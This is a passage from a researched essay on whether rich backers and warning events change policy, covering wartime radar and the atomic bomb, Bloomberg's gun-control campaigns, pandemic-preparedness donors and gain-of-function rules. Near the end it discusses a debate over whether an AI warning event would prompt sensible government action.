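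Radar locates an object by sending out radio waves and detecting the echo. Shorter waves need a smaller antenna, so a set using microwaves could fit inside an aircraft and find bombers or submarines at night. But no American transmitter could produce strong enough microwaves at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres.

The British had solved this problem. In September 1940 a mission under the scientist Sir Henry Tizard brought American researchers a cavity magnetron, a device small enough to carry in a wooden box. According to *American Scientist*, it was potentially 1,000 times as powerful as any microwave transmitter that American technicians knew, and it was first shown at Tuxedo Park on 29 September. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* places the first showing at Loomis's apartment in New York on 19 September. In mid-October Loomis's committee and the British met at Tuxedo Park and agreed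 to start with radar for night fighters, a navigation system, and radar to aim guns.

Several companies wanted the work, but according to Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII*, Loomis decided on a new organisation that would draw on industry, the armed forces and universities. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT dates from 24 October 1940, between three and a half and five weeks after the Americans first saw the magnetron, whereas Sachs and Szilard had waited four months after Roosevelt's decision for their $6,000. The laboratory started with about thirty people and had nearly 4,000 by August 1945, and its contracts came to about $107 million.

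Loomis also had a family connection to the War Department. Henry Stimson, whom Roosevelt made secretary of war in the summer of 1940, was Loomis's cousin, and Loomis had begun his career in Stimson's law firm. The NDRC was a civilian body with its own funds, so Loomis didn't need Stimson's money or permission to start the laboratory. The connection probably mattered more later, when the Army had to be willing to use what the laboratory built. Stimson appointed an MIT radar engineer, Edward Bowles, as his consultant, and Bowles helped turn laboratory equipment into weapons, especially against German submarines.

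The two attempts differed most in what happened after the first meeting. Sachs had private access to the president, but he had no laboratory, budget or official post. Once the committee existed, he and Szilard could only urge it to go faster. Loomis understood the magnetron when he saw it, and he chaired the committee that would decide what to do with it. His fortune had paid for the years of research that gave him his expertise and his scientific friends, while the government paid for the Radiation Laboratory itself. By the autumn of 1940 he was helping to run the government's programme.

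### Would it have happened anyway?

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the letter much changed when the United States got the bomb. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, something like the uranium committee might have started without the letter, and the decisive push came from the British. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he adds that the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into fission, and that a similar committee would certainly have existed by the time Bush set up the NDRC.

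MIRI's *New report* (2015), on researcher Katja Grace's study of Szilard, similarly concludes that the letter led to the committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. This isn't quite independent support, because Grace interviewed Wellerstein. He told her that his interpretations are stronger than those in most histories.

The Nuclear Museum, by contrast, says there is "no doubt" the letter was vital. The essay *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* also traces a slow chain of events from the letter to the Manhattan Project. The order of events gives both some support, since the committee came first and the bomb programme grew out of its successors. But the committee's chairman left the most important report of 1941 in his files, and Bush had to take the work away from him. The committee may even have done some harm by giving the impression that somebody was already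 dealing with the question.

Wellerstein allows that the letter had some effect, because the committee kept several scientists on uranium who might otherwise have gone to other war work. The early grants may also have somewhat hastened the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi and Szilard built in 1942. These effects are real, but much smaller than those usually credited to the letter.

Still, Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945 if matters had stayed as they were in early 1941. Oliphant, who came to ask about the missing report, and Bush, who had the authority to act on it, therefore deserve a good deal of credit. Private individuals could not easily have replaced either man, because Oliphant brought the findings of a government programme and Bush was already running one.

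Radar was even more likely to have gone ahead without its rich backer. In *Tuxedo Park*, a Physics Today review of a Loomis biography, a veteran of the Radiation Laboratory points out that American forces had radar before 1940. Their sets sent out short pulses and timed the echoes. Loomis had worked on Doppler radar, which detects movement from a change in the frequency of the returning wave, so the wartime sets did not descend from his research. The British had also decided on their own to share the magnetron, because they urgently needed airborne sets against German bombers. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, radar was among the NDRC's first priorities.

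Loomis probably affected how quickly the work was done and where. Without him, the companies might have divided it among themselves, or the NDRC might have spent the winter arguing over who should have it. Nobody can say how long the delay would have been, but a few months could have mattered a great deal in the war against submarines. His effect on radar therefore looks larger than Einstein's on the bomb, even though microwave radar would almost certainly have been developed without him.

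Both attempts were also easier than getting a safety law, because the government wanted the proposed weapons once it believed they would work. No industry stood to lose from them, and Congress did not have to vote on new rules. The same scientists did much worse when they asked for restraint. In March 1945 Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein to sign, urging Roosevelt to meet Szilard and discuss nuclear policy, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before seeing it.

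Bush had far better access than Szilard but also failed to get the policy he wanted. During the war he lobbied Stimson hard for international control of atomic weapons, under which the United States would give up its own bombs. In September 1945 he warned President Truman that the alternative was a secret arms race. Wellerstein notes that international control had many supporters at first, even among military men, who gave up on it as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

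## Michael Bloomberg and US gun law after Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Polls in the following months found that around 90% of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire mayor of New York, was ready to pay for a campaign. But like Bush in 1945, he wanted restrictions on a weapon, and he needed votes from a Congress where gun owners had well-organised allies.

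Bloomberg already had an organisation when the Sandy Hook shooting happened. In 2006 he and Thomas Menino, the mayor of Boston, had founded a coalition of mayors to campaign against illegal guns. It had grown from 15 mayors to more than 900 by March 2013, according to a press release from Mayors Against Illegal Guns (2013). It also had a specific proposal, to require a background check on every gun sale.

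### The Manchin–Toomey amendment

Federal law required licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to check whether a buyer was a felon or otherwise barred from owning a gun. The mayors' group said that about 40% of transfers happened without a check because of this exemption, but it took the figure from a 1990s telephone survey that included only 251 gun owners.

Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Pat Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania, wrote a compromise amendment. It would have required private sellers to go through a licensed dealer for sales at gun shows and sales advertised online or in a newspaper. Sales within a family and unadvertised sales between friends would still have needed no check. *The Public Safety and Second Amendment Rights Protection Act*, a summary from Senator Manchin's office, also lists several concessions to gun owners. The amendment would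 have prohibited a national gun registry, made misuse of the records a 15-year felony and let dealers sell handguns across state lines. It was therefore narrower than what the mayors had asked for.

The Senate voted on 17 April 2013, four months after the killings. Its leaders had agreed that every proposal that day would need 60 votes, and the amendment failed by 54 to 46. Forty-eight Democrats, two independents and four Republicans voted for it, and 41 Republicans and five Democrats voted against (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*). One of the five, the majority leader Harry Reid, supported the amendment but switched his vote to no so that he could call another vote later (Espo and Fram, *Gun control loses*, Associated Press, 2013). If all five had voted for it, the amendment would have had 59 votes and still needed one more Republican. Passing it in the Republican-controlled House looked harder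 still.

On the same day, four months after the primary school massacre, a ban on assault weapons got 40 votes in the Senate and a ban on high-capacity magazines got 46. The National Rifle Association (NRA) supported a proposal to loosen the rules on carrying concealed weapons across state lines. It also failed, but it got 57 votes, more than the proposal to extend background checks.

Some of the opposition came from the NRA's claim that the amendment would make lifelong friends and neighbours get the government's permission to pass guns to one another. Manchin called this a lie, and his own summary of the amendment mostly supports him, although two friends who made their deal at a gun show would have needed a check. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa had a better objection, that expanded checks would not have prevented Newtown. Supporters could reply that they wanted to reduce ordinary gun crime,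 which kills far more people, but then the massacre prompted their proposal without doing much to justify it.

### What $12 million of advertising bought

In the weeks before the vote, the mayors' group ran $12 million of television ads in 13 states. Bloomberg was paying for them himself, according to a New York Times report cited in the Associated Press' *Bloomberg, mayors group buy $12M in ads urging gun control*. NRA head Wayne LaPierre replied that Bloomberg "can't spend enough of his $27 billion" to impose his will on the public, as quoted in Roll Call's *Bloomberg, NRA Prepare for Senate Showdown* (2013).

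The group's press release listed 15 senators as targets, and ten of them voted no. The five who voted yes were three Democrats, the moderate Republican Susan Collins and Toomey, who had written the amendment. A campaign aimed at doubtful votes should expect to lose many of them, and nobody knows how the five would have voted without the advertisements. Still, it's hard to find a senator whom they clearly persuaded.

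Both sides promised to remember the vote at the next election. Espo and Fram pointed out that politicians in both parties regarded the NRA as unusually effective at elections, while Bloomberg's group had not yet been tested. Three of the Democrats who voted no, from Alaska, Arkansas and Montana, held seats that were up in 2014, so they had good reason to take the NRA's threat more seriously than Bloomberg's.

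Public support was also less solid than the 90% figure suggests. In an Associated Press poll, support for stricter gun laws in general fell from 58% in January to 49% in April, and from 60% to 40% among independents. Delay was helping the opponents, as Birkland's account would predict.

Bloomberg did try to carry out the threat. Within three weeks his group was running advertisements against Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, the only senator from the Northeast to vote no, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Mayors Against Illegal Guns hits airwaves in Pa and NH*.

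### The Colorado recalls

Colorado passed the kind of law that the Senate rejected. On 20 March 2013 Governor John Hickenlooper signed bills that extended background checks to private and online sales and limited magazines to 15 rounds. No Republican legislator had voted for them. The state had its own reason to act, since a gunman had killed 12 people in a cinema in Aurora the previous July. Hickenlooper had called for a debate on gun control the day before the Sandy Hook massacre, so the massacre cannot have prompted his change of mind.

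Gun-rights activists then used the recall, which lets voters remove a legislator before the end of a term. Colorado had adopted it in 1912, but nobody had yet used it against a state legislator. On 10 September 2013 voters recalled two Democrats, Senate president John Morse and Senator Angela Giron. Morse lost by only 343 votes and Giron by more, although her district normally favoured her party, according to The Columbian's *2 Colorado lawmakers ousted in gun control recalls* (2013).

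The two senators had much more reported money on their side. Sunlight Foundation's *Did guns beat money in Colorado recalls?* (2013) counts at least $4 million in contributions for them, against about $606,000 for the recall groups. The Columbian puts the senators' total at about $3 million. Bloomberg personally gave $350,000, slightly less than the NRA's $397,153. Groups on both sides also bought advertising that they did not have to report, so the true ratio is unknown, and the result is weaker evidence that money failed than the reported totals suggest.

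Bloomberg's involvement may even have hurt the senators. About 79% of the reported money on their side came from outside Colorado, and the NRA ran advertisements saying he was dictating the state's laws from afar. After the vote, one Republican candidate for governor declared that Colorado wasn't "a colony of Michael Bloomberg". When activists tried to recall a third Democratic senator, Hickenlooper asked the national gun-control groups to stay away. The senator resigned that November, apparently so that her party could keep the seat and its narrow majority.

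But the laws stayed in force because Democrats still held the legislature. The gun-control side lost two seats in the recalls, which may have frightened legislators in other states.

### Everytown and the $50 million pledge

Bloomberg reorganised his campaign a year after the Senate vote. On 16 April 2014 Everytown for Gun Safety (2014) announced its launch, and Bloomberg said he would spend at least $50 million on the cause that year. Everytown combined the mayors' group with Moms Demand Action, which Shannon Watts had founded the day after Sandy Hook. The mothers gave him the volunteers he had lacked in 2013, ordinary citizens who could turn up at a state legislature.

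The pledge was about two and a half times what the NRA spent on campaigning in 2014, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. Everytown planned to put staff in more than a dozen states, send questionnaires to candidates and sign up a million voters. It would keep pressing Congress but put more effort into state legislatures, elections and companies.

Everytown's announcement also cited gun laws that California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New York had passed in 2013. Everytown deserves little credit for these laws, since it did not yet exist. The mayors' group may have helped, but all six states had Democratic governors, and most of the states would probably have passed some gun law anyway.

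### Ballot measures in Washington, Nevada and Maine

In some states, voters can pass a law directly through a ballot measure. This suits a backer who has money and favourable polls but too little support in the legislature. Republican governors in Nevada and Maine vetoed background-check bills in 2013 (Fortune, 2016), and Everytown then helped put the question to voters.

Washington State came first, in November 2014. The campaign for background checks on private sales had raised $10.3 million shortly before the vote, including $6.6 million from Everytown and a few very rich people, among them Bloomberg, Bill Gates, Steve Ballmer and the venture capitalist Nick Hanauer. The Daily Herald's *Billionaires contribute big bucks to Initiative 594* contrasts this with an earlier gun measure in the state, which received $35,000 from Gates and $1,000 from Ballmer and lost by almost three to one. The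 2014 measure passed comfortably. Public opinion may have changed between the votes, and the two measures were different, so the win can't be credited to money alone.

Nevada's measure is the clearest case of Bloomberg's spending producing a law. It passed in 2016 by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million. Everytown supplied nearly $11 million of the more than $15 million behind it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states*, while Reuters (2016) put the NRA's spending against it at $4.8 million. Because the vote was so close, the measure would very likely have failed without Everytown's money.

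However, Nevada's Republican attorney general concluded that the measure was unenforceable, as Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)* records. It required dealers to run the new checks through the FBI, and the FBI declined to do them. Nevada had working background checks on private sales only after a new Democratic governor and legislature replaced the measure with a statute in 2019.

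Maine voted the same day as Nevada and rejected its measure by 394,157 votes to 366,770. According to NRA-ILA (2019), the NRA's lobbying arm, Everytown gave more than $5.288 million there, against $1.177 million from the NRA's side. NRA-ILA calculates that supporters spent $17.61 for every vote they received. It has an obvious interest in presenting Bloomberg's money as wasted.

In national polls, nine in ten Americans say they want background checks, yet Maine voted against them and Nevada barely voted for them. Nate Cohn of the New York Times argued in 2022 that voters don't really mean what they tell pollsters about guns. *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (Moore, 2022) replies that polls and ballots measure different things. Both may be partly right. Someone who likes the idea of background checks when a pollster asks may still vote against a particular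 measure after months of hearing that it would make lending a friend a rifle a crime. A backer who relies on polls taken just after an event will therefore tend to overestimate his support.

### Mass shootings and state laws, 1989–2014

Bloomberg's campaigns are only a handful of cases, in states that he and his allies chose. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) studied all fifty states over twenty-five years. They counted an incident as a mass shooting if it killed at least four people, had nothing to do with gangs or other crime, and included at least three victims who were not the killer's relatives or romantic partners. They collected 20,409 gun bills and the 3,199 laws that resulted.

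Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how a state's gun legislation changes after a mass shooting with how it changes over the same period in other states. The expected number of bills *y* in state *s* and year *t* is:

E[*y*] = exp(α*ₛ* + λ*ₜ* + δ*ₛt* + β·Shoot*ₛ,ₜ₋₁* + γ·X*ₛ,ₜ*)

α is the state's usual level of activity, λ captures whatever affected every state that year, δ gives each state its own trend, and X stands for other conditions such as unemployment. "Shoot" is 1 if the state had a mass shooting the year before and 0 if not, so exp(β) − 1 is the proportional change after a shooting.

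This change was about 15% for bills introduced, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. An hour of national evening news about guns after a shooting was associated with a further 13% increase. The response was also far out of proportion to the number of deaths. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of gun deaths, but Luca and colleagues estimate, with a good deal of uncertainty, that one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as roughly 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

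Luca and colleagues found that in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant change in either direction in states with Democratic-controlled legislatures. They also found no significant overall rise in enacted laws that tightened restrictions, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

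Shootings that killed ten or more people seem to be an exception, since states passed more laws tightening gun control after them, under both parties. Sandy Hook was one of these shootings, and Connecticut tightened its law in 2013. But the finding is based on only 11 cases, each covering one state in one year.

The study has other limits. Two people read a summary of each law to judge whether it tightened or loosened gun rules, and they agreed only 52% of the time, so the results on direction use just 37% of the laws. The term λ also absorbs any reaction that all states share, so a nationwide response to Sandy Hook would not show up. Luca and colleagues left out ballot measures, which Bloomberg relied on in Washington, Nevada and Maine. These limits give little reason to doubt that Republican legislatures loosened their laws, because the result held when the researchers dropped each state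 in turn.

### Why the direction depends on who holds power

A mass shooting convinces legislators that gun violence is urgent, but it doesn't change their minds about the remedy. Those who believe that guns cause killings see a reason to restrict them, and those who believe that armed citizens stop killers see a reason to arm teachers. The majority party can then pass the laws it already wanted.

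Florida both tightened and loosened its gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018. Within a month, its Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21. The next year it allowed teachers to carry guns in class, which one Republican legislator defended by saying it "allows the good guys to stop the bad".

Organisation also matters. Luca and colleagues cite research finding that supporters of gun rights were more likely than supporters of gun control to write letters and give money, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the NRA's membership. When an event put guns on the agenda, legislators heard mostly from supporters of gun rights, which Everytown was an attempt to change.

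Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, estimates that a mass shooting reduces the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happens. That could decide a close race, but it would not threaten most Republican majorities. A backer may therefore gain more by influencing who holds the majority before an event than by advertising after it. The people who now spend election money on AI policy seem to agree.

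### The federal act of June 2022

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Ten days earlier, another had killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. President Joe Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act on 25 June. Its main provisions were:

- a longer background check for buyers under 21, with a search of juvenile and mental-health records
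- money for states to run crisis programmes, including "red-flag" laws, under which a court can temporarily take guns from someone dangerous
- a ban on gun ownership for people convicted of violence against a dating partner, where the old ban had mainly covered spouses, people who lived together and parents of a shared child
- a broader definition of who counts as a gun dealer and so has to run checks
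- new federal crimes of gun trafficking and of buying a gun for somebody else who may not have one
- money for mental-health care and school security

Fifteen Republican senators voted for it, compared with four for Manchin–Toomey. By that October, Bloomberg had reportedly given causes and candidates more than $270 million in pursuit of tighter gun laws, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Michael Bloomberg and the Gun-Violence Prevention Movement* (2022).

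Bloomberg's money arguably deserves some of the credit. Christopher Poliquin, one of the three researchers behind the study of state laws, had told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected better organisation to produce, after each new event, well-informed advocates "ready to promote specific policies". The federal funding for red-flag laws fits this prediction. Everytown and other groups had spent years promoting such laws in the states, so Congress could fund an existing policy instead of having to invent one in a month.

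But much else had changed since 2013. The NRA had been through financial scandals and a failed bankruptcy filing. Two massacres had happened within ten days, the second in the home state of John Cornyn, the chief Republican negotiator. Only two of the fifteen Republicans were up for re-election that November, and four were retiring, including Toomey. Other gun-control groups had also lobbied for the act, and Bloomberg was not part of the negotiations.

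Congress would probably have approved money for schools and mental health after Uvalde anyway. Without a decade of paid organisers, the gun provisions might have been weaker or missing, but nobody can show this. Bloomberg also did not get the law he had run advertisements for in 2013. An occasional private seller at a gun show could still sell without a federal background check, the gap that Manchin and Toomey had tried to close.

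## Donors and pandemic policy after COVID-19

Donors who wanted governments to prepare for pandemics asked for something easier to grant than what Bloomberg wanted. They asked mainly for money and research, and no large group of voters stood to lose from that.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called for better preparation for epidemics in a TED talk in March 2015, during an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. He said that a highly infectious virus was more likely than a war to kill over ten million people in the next few decades. He asked for a medical reserve that could deploy alongside armed forces, exercises to rehearse an outbreak, better health systems in poor countries, and more research on vaccines and tests.

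Vaccine research got furthest. Canadian government scientists had made an Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys about a decade earlier, but companies had little commercial reason to test it in people until the epidemic. A trial in Guinea in 2015 showed it worked. In January 2017 the Gates Foundation, the British medical charity Wellcome and several governments launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for early development of vaccines that companies neglect. The founders wanted $1 billion for the first five years and started with $460 million. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledged $100 million each, and Norway, Japan and Germany supplied most of the rest.

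CEPI's first targets included MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, so it had relevant projects under way when COVID-19 appeared. Within two weeks of the virus's genome being published, CEPI announced money for three vaccine projects, including one at Moderna. Moderna would probably have had its vaccine about as soon without CEPI's money, since it was already working with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the federal government soon gave it far more. CEPI also helped to run COVAX, a scheme to supply vaccines to poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022.

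Gates was able to help create CEPI partly because he and Wellcome could pay for much of it themselves and no legislature had to pass new rules. He still did not have the standing reserve he wanted in 2022, when he proposed one again in a book about preventing the next pandemic. Even CEPI struggled to raise money after COVID-19. It asked for $3.5 billion for its next five years, and a summit in March 2022 raised about $1.5 billion.

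### The $30 billion that Congress did not spend

In 2021 the Biden administration proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, as part of the spending package that became Build Back Better. Democrats planned to pass it by reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. This avoided the 60-vote rule that had stopped the gun amendment, but the Democrats had only fifty senators and needed all their votes.

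By August, when COVID-19 had killed nearly 614,000 Americans, they were considering as little as $5 billion (Common Dreams, 2021). In September the White House published a bigger plan, costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, said it was vital to start with $15–20 billion, according to The Hill's *White House proposes $65B strategy for pandemic preparedness*. The administration asked for $15 billion of this in the package, but the version then moving through Congress had only $10 billion, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*.

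KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) gives a much larger figure for the original House bill, $51.8 billion, which also covers public health infrastructure and its workforce. Congress did not provide the money. Joe Manchin, co-author of the gun amendment, announced in December 2021 that he would not vote for the package, and the smaller law that Democrats passed the next summer left preparedness out. In March 2022 the administration had asked for even more, $88.2 billion over five years, in a budget request that White House (2022) called historic, but Congress did not provide that either.

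Few people argued against preparing for pandemics, but Democrats had to shrink a $3.5 trillion package in which preparedness was competing with paid leave and pre-kindergarten. Preparedness was at a disadvantage because nobody notices a pandemic that didn't happen, while parents would notice losing a nursery place. In Signé's terms, the agenda window had opened but the decision window had not.

### Bankman-Fried's campaign

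Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion, according to Fortune (2022). His brother Gabe had worked in Congress. Diamond's Washington Post investigation, *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic*, reports that from October 2021 the brothers and their network put at least $70 million into preventing the next pandemic.

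Gabe ran an advocacy group called Guarding Against Pandemics, whose main aim was to protect the $30 billion. Its first advertisements cost $150,000 and ran in Washington and the home states of key Democratic senators, including Manchin, according to InfluenceWatch. It later spent millions. In August 2021, Gabe complained that after an event as significant as COVID-19, "we have to fight for this $30 billion". The administration had already proposed the money, so the group was defending part of someone else's bill. It had access and advertising, but no volunteer base like the one Moms Demand Action brought to Bloomberg.

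After that failed, the brothers tried two other routes, according to a Puck story quoted by Election Law Blog. One was a California ballot measure to tax very high incomes and spend the money on preventing pandemics. The Bankman-Frieds' lobbying group gave $12 million, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy added $9.5 million. The measure was meant for the November 2022 ballot but did not appear on it.

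Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were also the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that supported work on biosecurity and AI. It was a steadier backer than Bankman-Fried. It had funded biosecurity researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and elsewhere since well before COVID-19, so some proposals and experts were ready when the pandemic came.

The brothers also tried to elect a few members of Congress who would put pandemics first. The best-known candidate was Carrick Flynn, a policy researcher who ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. On 17 May 2022 Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who got about twice as many votes. As in Colorado, the outside money became a campaign issue, and voters had to wonder why a cryptocurrency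 billionaire cared so much about their district. The $10 million could not make up for Flynn's lack of a local following, though his defeat doesn't show that election money is useless.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. Much of his fortune turned out to belong to his customers, and groups that had planned around it had to find other donors or return what they had received. ProPublica gave back the $1.6 million it had received of a $5 million grant for investigative reporting (ProPublica 2022). Stanford took down the announcement of a $1.5 million grant for pandemic research, according to Devex, and Open Philanthropy said it might support some of the charities affected.

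Congress nevertheless passed a pandemic law seven weeks later. On 29 December 2022 Biden signed the annual spending act, which included a bill by the Democrat Patty Murray and the Republican Richard Burr, the two senior members of the Senate health committee. The bill created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and made the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) subject to Senate confirmation. Section 2315 required the White House to review its policies on dangerous research and barred some federal funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China.

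The donors' groups had supported legislation like this, but its passage probably did not depend on them. Murray and Burr had got their bill through committee in March, and Congress often attaches bipartisan bills to spending acts that must pass. The law reorganised the agencies but did not provide the tens of billions of dollars that the donors had campaigned for.

### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

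In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), published nearly three months before Biden signed the spending act, Nate Soares of MIRI drew a gloomy conclusion from the response to COVID-19. He recalled advising people in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which both Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz belonged, in early 2021. He had told them to do everything they could to make the government sane about biological risks, because this was a practice run for AI.

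His main example was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new traits or strengthens old ones. Most of it is harmless. But some virologists make dangerous viruses more transmissible or more deadly, hoping to learn which natural strains to fear, and their critics think that an accident could start the very pandemic they want to prevent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning, with a cost of trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
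2. Banning risky virus research should be easy. Governments pay for much of it, and few people besides the researchers want it.
3. Despite "valiant effort", reformers had achieved approximately nothing.
4. Controlling AI is much harder, because huge economic forces favour rushing ahead and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. So an AI warning event probably won't make governments act sensibly.

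This is a concrete example of Muehlhauser's worry in 2013 that elites fail despite warnings. The example holds whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory, since a natural pandemic also shows how bad an engineered one could be. Soares considered two counterarguments. One is that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he said he did not really understand. The other is that the reformers' advisers may have been too junior in 2021 and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second view but doubted that sane advisers have much impact.

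### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a government can be incompetent at one task and competent at a harder one. COVID-19 was only one example, so he thought there was still some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would behave sanely on AI. He asked for the best cases of governments handling something comparable.

The commenters found several cases, but they were not very comforting. Mau thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. LawrenceC answered that both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and could coerce their allies. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them, such as chemical weapons, which are not very effective in modern war. If that is right, advanced AI would be hard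 to ban, because nearly everybody wants it.

Governments also acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and spent heavily on the Y2K computer bug before it had done any harm. These examples show that governments sometimes respond to danger, but they are weaker evidence about whether the response will be the one safety advocates want.

LawrenceC also argued that AI is a different kind of threat from COVID-19, since governments treat it as a matter of national security, it is less politicised, and governments already know how to carry out some useful measures, such as sanctions against China. The commenter quanticle replied that taking AI seriously in this sense may mean racing to build it first. Jacob Cannell made the same point using the atomic bomb, which governments developed faster after listening to scientists. The events of 1939–1941 support him, although he gave Einstein's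 letter too much credit.

Other replies argued that 2022 was early to judge, since policy campaigners often expect a major law to take six to ten years and several failed attempts. LawrenceC gave the example of California's campaigners for more housing, who were ineffective at first but had many wins about a decade later. He also said that effective altruists who worked on biological risk were mostly not trying to stop gain-of-function research, and another commenter could not name any project of theirs with that aim.

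This seems to me the most damaging reply to the third premise.

The donors had fought for $30 billion and lost, but they had barely asked for a ban on risky research, so the lack of a ban in 2022 is weak evidence of what they could have obtained. Vaniver, another commenter, countered that if they had passed up such an easy win, that was a bad sign for their policy work on AI.

Several people doubted that officials had seen COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories. The commenter Roko thought that strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin would bring significant action, and suggested paying for an independent investigation. Oliver Habryka expected the same ambiguity after an AI incident, when people could blame one company's evil chief executive instead of the technology. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects against natural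 viruses too. This is a good answer, because doubts about the Wuhan laboratory can't explain why the $30 billion vanished.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, had never expected much from governments, but they hoped that a warning event would change what AI companies did. Thomas Larsen estimated a less than 10% chance of a warning event, an 80% chance that one would shift a large amount of resources towards safety, and a 70% chance that this shift would lead to success, for a total of less than 6%. Eli Lifland thought a warning event was much more likely, at 75%, but gave a well-executed plan only a 5% chance of then turning a doomed future into a good one. After he included the chances of having a plan and the influence to carry it out, his total was 0.66%. Both Larsen and Lifland called their numbers rough.

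### Who restricted the research

The history of gain-of-function policy is a better test than Soares could have had in 2022. In 2012, two teams with NIH money published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Experts argued about them for years. In summer 2014, CDC staff were accidentally exposed to anthrax, a CDC laboratory shipped samples contaminated with H5N1, and somebody found old smallpox vials in an NIH refrigerator. That autumn, the government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts.

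Three laboratory mishaps, none of which caused an outbreak, led within months to a policy change that COVID-19 had not produced by the time Soares wrote. Nobody could dispute where the mishaps had happened. This supports Roko's point about evidence and suggests that the size of a warning event matters less than whether people agree on its cause.

The pause did not cover coronavirus studies led by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, which passed some of its funding to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The pause ended in 2017, when the government adopted a review process that does not seem to have rejected any proposal outright. After COVID-19, an expert board recommended tighter rules in 2023, and the Biden administration issued a new policy in May 2024. Institutions were due to start following it on 6 May 2025.

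One day before that, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the same order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and to suspend it in the United States. The new policy took more than fourteen months.

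*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for work that could do serious harm and has any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review borderline projects, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work remains mostly exempt, as does privately funded research, which the policy's first footnote says only a new statute could stop. The law firm Jones Day (2026) was still making that point in November.

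Some people who had wanted stricter rules were unhappy with the new ones. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the research, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects that officials had suspended in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

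Trump, his health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the NIH director Jay Bhattacharya brought about the restriction on gain-of-function research. By then, beliefs about a laboratory leak followed party lines, and Republicans held the White House. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* notes that Senator Rand Paul had repeatedly introduced bills for independent review. Scientists who campaigned against the research were surprised by the source of the help, which the virologist Wain-Hobson called "a most unexpected quarter" in *Caring, the problem within*.

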